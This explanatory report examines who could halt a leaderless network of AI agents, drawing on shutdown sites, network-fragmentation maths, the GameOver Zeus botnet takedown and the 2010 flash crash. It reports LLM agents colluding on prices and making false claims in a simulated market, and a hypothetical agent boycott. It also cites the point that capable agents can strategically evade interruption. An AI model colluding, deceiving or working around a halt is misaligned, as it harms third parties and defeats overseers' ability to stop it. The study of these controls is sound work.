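# Who can halt a leaderless network of AI agents

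## What a leaderless network of AI agents is, and what halting one means

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to plan and take actions through tools such as accounts, code and web services. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent works towards a goal it has been given. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle for agents that run on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI model that reads and writes text. The agent receives a task in ordinary words, writes a plan, acts through its tools, checks the result and plans again.

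A leaderless network is a set of AI agents that coordinate directly with one another, with no single party able to command them all. It can form without anyone designing it, when agents that belong to different people and firms find one another, exchange information and start to act on it together. If such a network does damage, it is not obvious who could switch it off, or what switching it off would involve.

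Halting an agent is difficult partly because it involves several parties. The owner is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent runs. The model provider is the company that runs the AI model the agent calls. The host, often a cloud company, supplies the server on which the agent's program runs. Banks, email companies and web shops issue the credentials (passwords, keys or tokens) that let the agent use their services. The model itself only produces text. When a model is asked to send an email, it writes a request, and the program that holds the email account does the sending, as the law professor Oren Perez (2026) explains in *The Law of Stop*. That program is conventional software, so cancelling the credential, closing the account or cutting the connection stops it, whatever the model writes.

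Suppose that several thousand firms each run a purchasing agent. Each agent watches its firm's stock, asks suppliers for quotes, places orders and pays for them up to a limit. The firms use models from half a dozen providers and rent servers from a few dozen hosts. One agent emails another firm's agent to ask what it paid for cardboard. The answer is useful, so it keeps asking, and asks other agents too. Soon the agents pool orders to reach a supplier's minimum. Some weeks later, a few thousand of them withhold orders from one supplier on the same day to make it cut its prices, and the supplier is running out of cash. No owner asked for this, and most have noticed only that packaging got cheaper.

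The example is invented, but agents have done something like it on a small scale. Li, Acquisti and colleagues examined 2,583 emails between agents in a simulated vending-machine market in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026). Each agent ran its own business for a simulated year, and all competed for the same customers. They could email each other privately but had no shared notepad, broadcast channel or central coordinator. Their instructions told them to make a profit and didn't mention collusion or deception. Some proposed fixing prices anyway. In one email, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 told an agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro that several operators had been discussing prices, and suggested $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water.

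Such emails made up under 3% of the total. Li and colleagues classed 12.6% of all emails as misaligned, mostly for false factual claims, and about a fifth of those involved collusion. They counted proposals whether or not anyone acted on them, and a typical run had four agents rather than several thousand. Still, agents with separate owners and rival models began to coordinate using only email. The researchers also reasonably treated pooled purchasing as neutral, since buying together to reach a minimum order is normal business. This makes it hard to say when the purchasing agents went wrong.

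### One controller, a shared platform, or direct contact

How hard a group of agents is to stop depends a good deal on how it is coordinated. A firm that runs a thousand agents of its own will often have a manager, either a person or another agent, assign their tasks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists clear accountability among the advantages of this design and a single point of failure among its drawbacks. That single point of failure helps anyone who wants to stop the agents, and the number of agents hardly matters if one firm can switch them all off.

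Agents belonging to many owners may also meet on a shared platform, such as a marketplace or a message board. The platform's operator runs neither the agents' programs nor their models, so it cannot command them, but it can close the platform. Such a platform is a chokepoint, meaning a component that many agents depend on and that one party, or a few, can close.

When agents contact one another directly, there may be no such component. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes how coordination can then arise from local interactions: agents bid for tasks, pass information from neighbour to neighbour, make decisions in small groups, or change something shared that other agents later read. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) observes that agents built by different developers, on different models, for different objectives, have no natural central point of control. It contrasts them with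 blockchains, whose computers compete under a fixed protocol. The purchasing agents have no protocol beyond email, so there are no shared rules to which anyone could add a stop command.

In practice, the line between using a platform and direct contact is blurred, because agents need some way to find one another. Sander and colleagues compared nine communication protocols, the sets of rules by which agents exchange messages with other agents or with tools. Four use a central registry, or directory, four require the agent to know the address beforehand, and only one offers peer-to-peer discovery. Closing the registry might not break a network that uses one of the first four, because the classification counts a protocol as registry-based if it offers a registry at all, even where agents can do without it.

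Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google developed, is in the registry group, but the A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* also describes two ways to find agents without a registry. An agent can publish a description of itself at a standard address on its own web domain, or an owner can enter another agent's details by hand. *We Have All the Cards* (2026), a security study from November, also finds that A2A prescribes no discovery mechanism of its own. The Agent Network Protocol is in the registry group too, but the *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (2025) describes how an agent that knows one domain name can read the list of agents there and explore the network level by level. Even an agent that found its partners through a registry can keep their addresses, so closing the registry is a good way to stop new connections but may not end existing ones.

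### Four different things that "shutting it down" can mean

The supplier in the example wants someone to shut the network down. That could mean any of four things, each of which requires different measures.

Halting the network, in the strict sense, means making the agents stop acting, so that there are no more quotes, orders or payments. Breaking up its coordination leaves the agents running but prevents them from acting together, so that each goes back to buying for its own firm. Preventing spread keeps more agents from joining but doesn't affect those already in the network. Undoing the effects means repairing what the agents have done, which here might involve reinstating orders, compensating the supplier and deleting the price data that passed between competitors.

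Achieving one of these does not achieve the others. If the email companies block all messages between the agents, coordination stops, but an agent may still have a note in its memory to avoid the supplier until prices fall. If every owner switches off its agent at noon, the network halts, but the supplier does not get its orders back. It may even lose more, since firms that handed purchasing to an agent may have no one left who knows how to do it. Public warnings might keep other firms' agents from joining the scheme without stopping the existing members.

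Interrupting an agent does not undo the effects it has already had outside its own computing environment, such as messages sent, payments made and records changed. Perez calls these effects the blind spot of stopping. Law can limit the damage beforehand. For selected actions, Perez proposes a mandatory delay between an instruction and its irreversible effect, such as holding a transfer for a time before it settles. The aims of stopping agents and reversing their effects can also conflict. Cutting the power is a very blunt way to halt agents, and it may corrupt the logs needed to work out which orders to reverse.

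So the aim should be chosen before the tool. If the only harm is the boycott, breaking up the coordination would be enough, and would cause far less disruption than stopping thousands of firms from buying supplies. But if the agents were emptying bank accounts, breaking up the coordination would still leave each one doing so independently.

### Where a running agent can be halted

Perez identifies six sites at which someone can interrupt a running agent. Different parties control them, and at each one something survives the halt.

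| Halting site | Who typically controls it | What a halt there does | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | Ends the flow of new instructions | Instructions already issued, which the program may still carry out |
| Interfaces to tools and services | The firm that deploys the agent | Takes a tool away from the agent | The program, which may retry, use another tool or find another route |
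| The program's server | The deploying firm or its cloud host | Stops the program | The possibility of starting it again elsewhere |
| The model's servers | Model provider | Stops the model from answering requests | The program, with its earlier tool calls under way |
| The chips | Chip maker or regulator | Withholds processing power | Chips already in use: export controls govern who acquires them, not what they run |
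| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Turns off the equipment | All effects elsewhere; logs may be lost |

Perez warns that the list is not exhaustive and that its order is not a shutdown sequence. In a footnote, he adds a seventh site, the channel through which agents communicate, which became apparent when about 1,200 OpenAI agents organised themselves in July 2026. Closing the channel breaks up coordination but leaves the agents running, so it serves a different aim from the other six.

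The table describes a single agent. In the purchasing network, each row involves several parties, and their number varies widely from row to row. Several thousand owners control the tool interfaces, a few dozen hosts control most of the servers on which the programs run, and half a dozen model providers control nearly all the models. The communication channel belongs to all the companies that carry the firms' email, whereas on a shared platform it would belong to one operator.

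On these numbers, a single model provider could stop perhaps a sixth of the network in one move. But a purchasing agent sending emails about cardboard looks much like any other customer, and a provider that cannot tell the colluding agents apart must either cut off everyone who uses the model or leave the agents alone. A firm may also have set its program to switch to a second provider when the first stops responding. Some agents will run on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The makers of these models cannot withdraw them, so the owner or the host controls the model instead.

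*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that, in general, stopping one instance ends the wider activity only if the remaining components depend on it or someone can interrupt them too. It adds that a distributed network is not inherently uncontrollable, because isolation, monitoring and agreed shutdown procedures can preserve the ability to intervene. That seems right, but someone has to agree on the procedures in advance, and none of the forty AI laws, standards and company policies that Perez surveyed provides for a halt at several sites at once.

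Without such a procedure, only voluntary cooperation remains. Perez's precedent is the response to Conficker, a computer worm that began to spread in November 2008. Antivirus companies, internet domain registries and service providers worked together to contain it. One participant recalled that the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

### Four questions about any halt

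A list of sites shows what is physically possible. Perez argues that a halt also needs institutions, and he examines every stopping arrangement, from escalators to AI, with the same four questions:

- What can be stopped? This includes where, by whom, how quickly and with what harm to bystanders. He calls these the technical affordances.
- Who may stop it, under what conditions and over whose objections? This is interruption authority.
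- On what evidence? He calls the signals that justify a halt epistemic triggers.
- Whose knowledge counts in deciding that the evidence is good enough? This is epistemic standing.

An escalator has easy answers to all four. There is a red button at the bottom, anyone present may press it, the trapped passenger is in plain view, and no expertise is necessary to see that something is wrong. (People still fail to press it. Perez describes a man in Massachusetts who was caught in an escalator in February 2026 while riders walked past for over twenty minutes, and who died ten days later.)

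The purchasing network has no single off switch. Each owner may switch off only its own agent, and a host may close a customer's account if the contract allows it. Some agents may have no functioning owner, for example if a firm has gone bankrupt but its server bill is paid up to the end of the year. In a passage quoted in Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Jonathan Zittrain warns about this sort of case. He says agents may end up like space junk without a framework for identifying them, who set them up, and "how and under what authority to turn them off".

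Evidence that would justify a halt is also hard to gather. Neither an email asking about the price of cardboard nor a postponed order would be enough. Perez describes the same problem in an assistant that drifts from its task one reasonable step at a time. No single step warrants intervention, and the drift is visible only when the steps are viewed together. The purchasing agents' actions are spread across several thousand firms, none of which can see the others' records. The supplier has the best view, because the orders all vanished from its books on one day, but that doesn't give it the right to stop anything.

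Perez's central complaint about AI is this mismatch, in which the party with legal authority may lack the technical means, the party that recognises the danger may have neither authority nor means, and the party that profits may have no incentive to act. In the example, a competition regulator would have the legal authority, the supplier would recognise the danger, and the owners would profit from the cheap packaging.

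### Why removing agents one at a time works badly

Someone could halt the agents one at a time by identifying each one and getting its owner or host to switch it off. This is a very inefficient way to break up the network, and a result from the mathematics of networks shows how inefficient it is.

Take a network in which the links between agents are random and each agent has k links on average. Remove a fraction p of the agents at random. Each surviving agent loses about the same fraction of its contacts, so the average falls to k(1 − p). Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2000), in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, give the condition under which such a network disintegrates, meaning that it splits into small disconnected parts and no group containing a sizeable share of the whole remains. Follow a link to some agent and count its other links, the ones that lead onwards. If there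 is more than one on average, the chain keeps branching and a large connected group survives. If there is less than one, the chains die out. In a randomly linked network the average number of onward links equals the average number of links per agent, so the breaking point comes where

k(1 − p) = 1, which gives p = 1 − 1/k.

Suppose the purchasing network has grown to 10,000 agents with an average of 10 links each. Then p = 1 − 1/10 = 0.9, so someone must remove 9,000 agents to break the network into small, disconnected groups.

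Nearly all the fragmentation comes at the end. After 5,000 removals, the survivors still have five links each on average, and the same model implies that over 99% of them still belong to one connected group. After 8,000 removals, about 1,600 of the remaining 2,000 do. Sparser networks are easier to break up. The share of agents that must be removed is about 67% with three links per agent and 98% with fifty, and adding a link takes an agent little more than sending an email.

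These figures are rough, and they mostly understate how hard it is to break up a network by removing agents. The formula assumes that removed agents stay removed and that the remaining agents make no new contacts, but owners can restart their agents, and agents can write to strangers. It also assumes that links are spread fairly evenly, but many real networks have hubs, a few members with very many links, which random removal seldom hits. Cohen and colleagues calculated that over 99% of the nodes in the Internet's physical structure would have to be removed at random to break it up. *Network robustness and fragility* allows for a limit on the size of the hubs and still finds that a network of this type can lose more than 80% of its nodes at random and keep its large-scale connectivity.

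However, the same analysis finds these networks relatively fragile when someone removes the hubs, their best-connected nodes, first. Finding the hubs requires a map of which agents communicate with each other. Nobody has such a map of the purchasing network, though a large email company might have a useful part of it.

The extreme case of a hub is a single directory. Suppose the 10,000 agents store no addresses and look one another up in one directory for every exchange. Closing the directory would then break every link at once, achieving with one removal what otherwise took 9,000. If the agents do store addresses, as A2A permits, closing the directory only stops them from making new contacts. Anyone planning to break up a network by closing its directory would want to know first whether the agents store addresses.

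The formula describes only whether the network stays connected. After 9,000 removals the network has broken into separate pieces, but 1,000 agents are still running, each with its model, its credentials and its firm's money. Closing the directory is far quicker but leaves all 10,000 agents running.

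## Peer-to-peer botnets: the 2014 operation against GameOver Zeus

Police and security researchers have broken up large botnets that had no central server, without switching off the infected computers one at a time. A botnet is a set of computers that criminals have infected with malicious software (malware) and can control remotely, usually without the owners noticing. Each infected computer is a bot, and whoever controls the bots is the botmaster. Criminals use botnets to steal bank passwords, send spam and flood websites with traffic.

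The first botnets had a central server. *Anatomy of a Massive P2P Botnet Takedown* (Andriesse, 2018) describes how early bots joined a chat room and waited for orders, while later ones fetched their orders from a web server. These botnets were easy to run, but defenders could disable one just by taking out its server. Botmasters added spare servers, and some later moved to peer-to-peer designs, in which each bot knows the addresses of some other bots and passes orders along.

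GameOver Zeus was a botnet of this kind. It appeared in September 2011 as a new version of Zeus, a family of programs that steal bank credentials. By then security companies routinely tracked and blocked the servers of the older versions. *Highly resilient peer-to-peer botnets are here*, by Andriesse, Rossow and colleagues, describes the new design as an apparent attempt to withstand such blocking. The FBI put losses in the United States at more than $100 million. The gang also used the botnet to install CryptoLocker, a program that encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom for the key.

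GameOver Zeus was decentralised but not leaderless. A small group of botmasters could control every bot through commands carrying a digital signature that only they could produce, and the bots rejected commands from anyone else. Defenders therefore had to cut the bots off from the botmasters, which was simpler than stopping several hundred thousand bots acting independently.

### Three ways to reach a bot

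*Declaration of Special Agent Elliott Peterson* (Peterson, 2014), written for a court by the FBI agent on the case, describes the three channels the botmasters had to their bots.

In the peer layer, every bot kept a list of other bots' addresses, called a peer list, and regularly checked that those bots still responded. Bots swapped entries from these lists and passed on new settings daily and new versions of the program weekly. The botmasters could update nearly the whole botnet within 24 hours.

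The botmasters built the proxy layer by promoting a few thousand bots, generally ones that had been in the network for a long time and were often online. These proxies relayed commands to the other bots and carried stolen data back towards the criminals' servers.

The last channel, a fallback, relied on a formula in each bot that generated 1,000 nonsense domain names a week, with endings such as .com, .org and .ru. At least once a week, and whenever it had fewer than 25 peers, a bot picked a random place in the list and tried one name after another until a server answered and gave it a fresh peer list. The botmasters could therefore recover a lost bot by registering a single name. To prevent this, defenders had to deny the botmasters all 1,000 names every week, or about 52,000 a year.

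### Why earlier attempts failed

Before 2014, researchers had tried several times to take over GameOver Zeus by sinkholing it, or redirecting the bots' traffic to a server that defenders run. One of the experts behind the eventual takeover told Krebs on Security (2014) anonymously that the team hadn't known about the botnet's proxies during the first attack, so the bots they had cut off from one another could still communicate with the criminals.

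The bots' fallback was another obstacle, because a bot that went seven days without an update would start looking for a way back into the network. In *SoK*, Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues tested prototype attacks on the live peer-to-peer botnets of 2012 and concluded that sinkholing GameOver Zeus would work only temporarily while the fallback survived.

Peterson told the court that the botmasters had updated the botnet many times after researchers sinkholed it or published its weaknesses. Rossow and colleagues ran into one defence, an automatic blacklist that blocked any address that contacted a bot too often. But one of the experts whom Krebs on Security interviewed said the gang had "clearly overreacted" in places and added features that the defenders later used against it.

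### Mapping a network that nobody can see whole

Defenders had to find the bots before they could redirect them. Rossow and colleagues compared two methods of finding them. A crawler starts from a few known bots, requests each one's peer list, then does the same with the bots on those lists. A sensor is a fake bot that gets its address onto other bots' peer lists and waits for those bots to contact it.

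In 24 hours the crawler found 63,976 addresses in GameOver Zeus, but it could reach bots at only 8,306 of them. Most of the other computers sat behind routers or firewalls that blocked incoming connections. Over the same period, 193,495 addresses contacted the sensor. This figure overstated the number of machines, because about 19% of the bots used more than one address in a day. When the researchers counted bots by identifier instead, they got about 140,000. The membership also changed quickly, with up to 25,000 new infections a day.

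So the map was always incomplete, but the researchers didn't need to reach every bot directly. When they put a sinkhole's address on the lists of bots they could reach, those bots passed it on to bots they couldn't, through the same mechanism that kept the network connected.

Rossow and colleagues considered using such access for partitioning, which destroys the links between bots until the network falls apart, or sinkholing, which replaces those links with ones that lead to the defenders. Both methods attack the links and leave the machines running, so neither requires the mass removals that the fragmentation formula implies. The researchers preferred sinkholing because partitioning leaves defenders unable to reach the bots again and with no record of which computers need cleaning. However, a sinkhole is easier for botmasters to spot and attack.

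They also tried isolating single bots. The ones that accepted incoming connections recovered quickly, because other bots still had their addresses and contacted them again. This kind of attack has to cover the whole network at once, and the same would presumably be true of AI agents that store one another's addresses.

### Operation Tovar, step by step

The takeover, known as Operation Tovar, followed two and a half years of study. Caldwell (2014) described the steps in *Assistant Attorney General Leslie R. Caldwell Delivers Remarks*. On 7 May 2014, Ukrainian authorities seized and copied command servers in Kiev and Donetsk. On 19 May, US prosecutors obtained sealed charges against Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian accused of running the botnet. On 28 May, a court in Pittsburgh issued the orders needed for the technical plan. Early on 30 May, police began seizing servers in seven countries.

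Seizures alone would not have been enough, because the gang could rent new servers. Over the same weekend, the technical team therefore attacked all three channels. Sandee, Werner and Peterson (2015), in *Gameover Zeus*, later explained each part:

- In the peer layer, the team replaced the entries in bots' peer lists with the addresses of sinkholes. This stopped the bots from passing updates to one another, but they could still communicate with the criminals through the proxies.
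- In the proxy layer, the team put sinkholes on the bots' lists of proxies. A bot would not switch to a new proxy while its current one worked, so internet providers had to help make the working proxies unreachable.
- For the fallback, researchers had reconstructed the formula and could calculate each week's names in advance. They pointed the names at their own server, which gave any bot that called a peer list of the defenders' choosing.

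Accounts differ on whether the gang resisted. Caldwell said the criminals tried countermeasures in real time over the weekend. One expert in the Krebs on Security interview was surprised that they "didn't fight back". Perhaps the expert considered the attempts too feeble to count, but the public record isn't enough to confirm this.

It is also unclear exactly how long the takeover took. The same expert explained that at some point the defenders control a critical mass of the bots, but it is hard to tell when because nobody sees the entire botnet. The defenders inferred that they had succeeded because nothing changed for a while. A regulator trying to confirm that a network of AI agents had stopped might have to rely on a similar inference.

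### What the court could compel

The US government relied on laws that let it seek injunctions against continuing fraud and illegal interception of communications. It applied in secret, without notifying the defendants. Peterson justified this by saying that a warned botmaster could quickly and easily move servers or change how the bots communicated.

The resulting orders told Bogachev and four people known only by nicknames to stop, though they were unlikely to comply. The useful orders applied to third parties that had done nothing wrong. According to the UK's National Crime Agency (2014), these included four domain registries, which manage all names with a given ending, and 20 US internet providers. The registries had to redirect the botnet's names to the substitute server, and the internet providers had to block the names ending in .ru.

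The court couldn't give orders to the Russian registry, so the operation depended on the registry blocking the names voluntarily, which it did. One of the experts told Krebs on Security that .ru was "always a challenge", but that personal connections in the domain-name community helped. The *Second Amended Preliminary Injunction* (2014) of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania records that by November the blocking was working well enough for the court to drop the internet providers' duty.

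The same injunction let the government use the substitute servers to collect addressing and routing information from the bots that contacted them, but no content. A sinkhole has to be maintained for as long as infected machines keep contacting it. The authority to collect this information expired regularly, so the court renewed it in July, September and November, and the registries had to keep the domain names locked throughout.

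Disabling CryptoLocker's servers also prevented people whose files it had just encrypted from paying the ransom to get the key. Peterson disclosed this to the court and argued that it would affect few people, since the ransom note gave victims only 72 hours to pay. This was probably right, but those few might have lost their files because of the operation.

### Infections before and after

Redirecting the bots did not remove the malware from the infected computers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* describes the plan for removing it. The FBI recorded the addresses of the computers that contacted the substitute servers and gave them to the US government's computer emergency team, which passed them to its counterparts abroad and to private companies that could help the owners remove the malware. The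 police did not look inside the computers.

Authorities took control of the botnet much faster than infected computers were cleaned. By July, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*, all or nearly all the active bots were communicating only with the substitute server. Infections, however, had fallen by 31%. CRN's trade-press article *DOJ* gives the underlying counts as 200,407 in early June and 137,863 on 7 July.

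Many machines stayed infected for much longer. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (van Eeten, Lone and colleagues, 2016) used the sinkhole's records to compare countries and internet providers. An average of about 95,000 different addresses a day still appeared in its data, which covered 2015 and part of 2014.

| Period | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | About 140,000 in a day | Bot identifiers that contacted a sensor | Rossow and colleagues |
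| May 2014 | About 250,000 | Active bots at any one time, out of 500,000 to 1 million infected computers | Peterson |
| 30 May to 2 June 2014 | More than 300,000 | Computers freed from the botmasters' control | Caldwell |
| Early June 2014 | 200,407 | Infected computers | CRN |
| 7 July 2014 | 137,863 | Infected computers | CRN |
| 2015 and part of 2014 | About 95,000 a day | Different internet addresses in the sinkhole data | van Eeten and colleagues |

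The rows don't form a single series, since some count machines and others count addresses. For example, the drop from more than 300,000 to 200,407 within a week may reflect a change in what officials counted. The 31% fall is the most reliable comparison because both figures came from the same server.

### How long takedowns last

The takedown kept the old GameOver Zeus network out of its operators' hands, but it did not keep the operators out of business for long. On 10 July 2014, six weeks after the takeover, Krebs on Security (2014) reported that spam was spreading new malware that shared about 90% of its code with the original. The gang had to infect new victims because it had not recovered the old bots.

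Kelihos, a botnet used mainly for spam, came back repeatedly. Researchers sinkholed the first version in September 2011 and the second in March 2012. By November 2012 a third was running with effectively the same protocol, and Rossow and colleagues expected the same attack to work again. Andriesse calls this a strategy of disposable botnets. The operators could abandon one because malware from other botnets, already on many computers, would install the next. To stop the cycle, defenders would have had to take down those other botnets, which were harder targets. In 2017 the U.S. Department of Justice was still asking a court to order the alleged operator of Kelihos to stop (*United States' Memorandum of Law*).

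A botnet that is hard to attack doesn't necessarily last longer. Rossow and colleagues found that peer-to-peer botnets had survived for between eight months and five years. ZeroAccess was among the longest-lived, although their prototype attack suggested that it was fairly easy to sinkhole. A weak botnet may survive because nobody organises an attack on it.

Conficker, the worm that a voluntary coalition contained, provides the longest record of what happens to a botnet after containment. Its bots tried to contact different domain names every day, so the coalition registered some of those names and logged every computer that contacted them. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used six years of these logs to estimate how quickly different countries cleaned up their infected machines. Nearly a million machines were still infected even though the attackers had abandoned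 the botnet, and national clean-up centres had made no visible difference.

Sinkhole logs suit this kind of study because almost all the machines that contact a sinkhole are infected. The logs cannot show whether the criminals have started again with different malware, so a falling count of infected machines is evidence only about the old network.

I don't think the two cases show that court orders work and voluntary coalitions don't.

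The coalition kept Conficker out of its makers' control, though it could not compel anyone to cooperate. The court orders of 2014 bound registries and internet providers but not the owners of infected computers. In both cases, defenders gained control of the network much faster than anyone cleaned the machines. Van Eeten and colleagues suggest that Conficker's cleanup was slow partly because nobody had used the botnet for large-scale harm, so internet providers had less incentive to deal with it.

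### Deleting malware from other people's computers

Police could avoid the slow clean-up by removing the malware themselves. This is technically difficult for most peer-to-peer botnets, because the bots accept only signed commands and defenders don't have the key. Rossow and colleagues noted that defenders could sometimes disinfect machines remotely by exploiting flaws in the malware. They added that researchers considered this unethical because a mistake could damage a stranger's computer.

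Some botnets were less well protected. Dutch police took over one called Bredolab in 2010 and, according to Andriesse, received a Big Brother Award for it, a satirical prize for invading privacy. In 2011 a US court let the government respond to bots in another network, Coreflood, with a command to stop running. This was a halt in the strict sense, but the malware started again when the owner restarted the computer.

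A more recent operation went further. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted a version of PlugX, spying malware that it attributed to hackers backed by the Chinese government, from about 4,250 computers and networks in the United States. French police and the security company Sekoia had worked out how to make the malware delete itself. The FBI tested the command to check that it didn't affect anything else on the computer, then used it under nine warrants, the first dated August 2024.

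Rule 41 of the US Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure is the legal basis for remote operations across many districts. An amendment in December 2016 allowed a single judge to issue a warrant for remote access to hacked computers in five or more judicial districts. Before that, investigators might have needed a separate warrant in each district. The rule covers searching computers and seizing or copying their contents, and prosecutors have treated deleting malware as a form of seizure.

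### How well the comparison fits AI agents

Every GameOver Zeus bot ran essentially the same program, so in 2014 the defenders could use one method to exploit the same weakness on hundreds of thousands of machines. The purchasing agents from the earlier example run on half a dozen models, inside programs that thousands of firms have set up differently. One agent might accept a false address that another would check and reject. The comparison with the botnet would be closer if most of the agents used the same software to communicate, because a flaw in that software would affect nearly all of them.

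The bots were also predictable. A bot that was cut off followed a fixed formula, so researchers could calculate where it would go next and get there first. An AI agent that loses contact with its partners can make a new plan, such as writing to an address on a company's website or posting a message where other agents may look. According to Perez, what is new about agentic AI is that a sufficiently capable system can act strategically to get around an interruption. The human operators of GameOver Zeus could also adapt, and could redesign the botnet within a day. Secrecy and speed were enough to beat them because there were only a few of them, whereas every member of a network of agents might be able to improvise.

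Cutting off the botmasters made the bots nearly harmless because they could no longer receive orders or send back stolen passwords. A leaderless network has no botmaster, so sinkholing the messages between the purchasing agents would break up their coordination but not halt them.

Most agents are in one respect easier to stop than GameOver Zeus bots, because they depend on a model that runs on a provider's servers. Each bot carried all the code it needed, so defenders had to target domain names instead. Agents that run on open-weight models don't have to depend on a provider in this way.

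The most important legal difference between the botnet and a network of AI agents is consent. The owners of the infected computers were victims, and no one with a legitimate interest wanted the bots to keep running, so a court could easily find that stopping them would prevent harm. AI agents mostly run because their owners want them to, and many do useful work alongside anything harmful. The 2014 orders rested on fraud and wiretapping, and a boycott of a cardboard supplier is neither. Rule 41's provision for hacked computers would not help either, since nobody has hacked the firms' computers. A government would need other legal grounds. It would also have to weigh the losses of owners who had done nothing wrong, which is a separate question from whether any of them were liable.

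Consent does make the owners easier to reach. People warned about GameOver Zeus had to find and remove a program designed to hide, whereas a firm warned about its purchasing agent knows where the agent is and can switch it off within minutes. The firm may still choose to leave it running because the agent buys packaging cheaply.

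## Trading algorithms: the 2010 flash crash and automatic market halts

Stock exchanges can stop thousands of automated traders at once, even though the traders' owners want them to keep running and most have done nothing wrong. They do this with circuit breakers, rules that automatically pause trading when a measured quantity, usually a price, crosses a set limit. The traders are algorithms, programs that decide when to buy and sell. Most are far simpler than AI agents, but like the purchasing agents, they belong to many competing firms and nobody controls them all.

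An exchange is a chokepoint because it runs the computer that matches buyers with sellers. When the matching stops, no algorithm can trade there.

### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The flash crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The contract trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published their staff's findings in September 2010. The CFTC's site lists them under the heading *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the findings at length.

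At 2:32 p.m. New York time, on a day when prices were already volatile, a fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. It used an algorithm with a target selling rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The company's earlier sale of that many contracts, done partly by hand, had taken more than five hours.

High-frequency traders, whose algorithms buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. They rarely hold much for long, so they soon sold them, often to one another. In the 14 seconds starting at 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

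All this reselling counted as volume, and the fund company's algorithm sold faster when volume rose. Its target was 9% of volume, so it would sell 1,800 contracts a minute when volume was 20,000 a minute and 5,400 when volume was 60,000, even if the extra trades were the same contracts passing back and forth. Algorithms from different firms therefore amplified one another's effects without exchanging messages.

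By 2:45:28, unfilled buy orders for the E-mini had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. A CME safeguard called Stop Logic then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, because the next trades would have moved the price too far. During the pause, traders could submit, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none. It then set a new starting price by auction and resumed trading. The price steadied, then rose, and by 3:08 it had nearly returned to its level before the drop.

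The five-second pause gave buyers enough time to return, and the CME did not have to find out whose program was responsible. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the algorithm that had been selling before the pause kept selling into the rising market until 2:51.

But the pause covered only one market. Individual shares and exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which are baskets of shares that trade as a single share, kept falling because they had few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Some shares sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, which undid the worst effects, but the 60% cutoff was arbitrary, and an investor who had sold at 59% below the earlier price got nothing back.

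### The dispute over causes

Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini transaction on the day of the crash and the three days before it. They classed the 16 most active intermediaries, among more than 15,000 accounts, as high-frequency traders. Together, these traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. Their trading pattern did not change significantly as prices fell, although slower intermediaries changed theirs.

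This doesn't entirely clear the high-frequency traders, who sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively shortly before the pause, as prices fell considerably further. But it means that behaviour that had seemed harmless on Monday was part of Thursday's crash. A regulator looking for algorithms that had started to behave oddly might have found little wrong with the fastest ones.

The seller's role is also in dispute. CNNMoney (2010) reported that the press had widely identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, which said it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day. In a statement reproduced in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, the company pointed out that the E-mini had rallied during its trade. This is a weak defence, since the algorithm was still running during the recovery. Nanex, a market-data company, argued that the seller had never submitted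 orders for immediate execution, but the economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half of its orders were for immediate execution.

In 2015, five years after a five-second trading pause stopped the E-mini's fall, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao with trying to push prices down by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, pleaded guilty the following year, but how much his orders contributed to the crash remains unclear.

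### Why the existing halt failed, and what replaced it

The United States had a market-wide circuit breaker in 2010, but it did not halt trading during the flash crash. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) explains why. The rule called for a halt if the Dow Jones index fell by 10%, and the market fell by 9% that afternoon. A slightly deeper fall would not have halted trading either, because the rule required a 20% fall after 2:30 p.m.

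An earlier version had the opposite problem. Its limits were set in index points, so they became smaller percentages as the index rose. On 27 October 1997, a fall of 350 points, only 4.5%, halted trading for half an hour. Prices fell again after trading resumed and soon reached the second limit.

Since 2012, US rules have based market-wide halts on how far the S&P 500 falls below the previous day's close. A fall of 7% halts all share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% halts it for another 15. Neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m. onward. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day.

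Individual stocks have their own limits, known as Limit Up-Limit Down. For most large companies, nobody may trade at a price more than 5% above or below the average price of the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of this band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. Smaller companies have wider bands. The rule blocks trades like the penny trades of 2010 before they happen, so nobody has to cancel them afterward.

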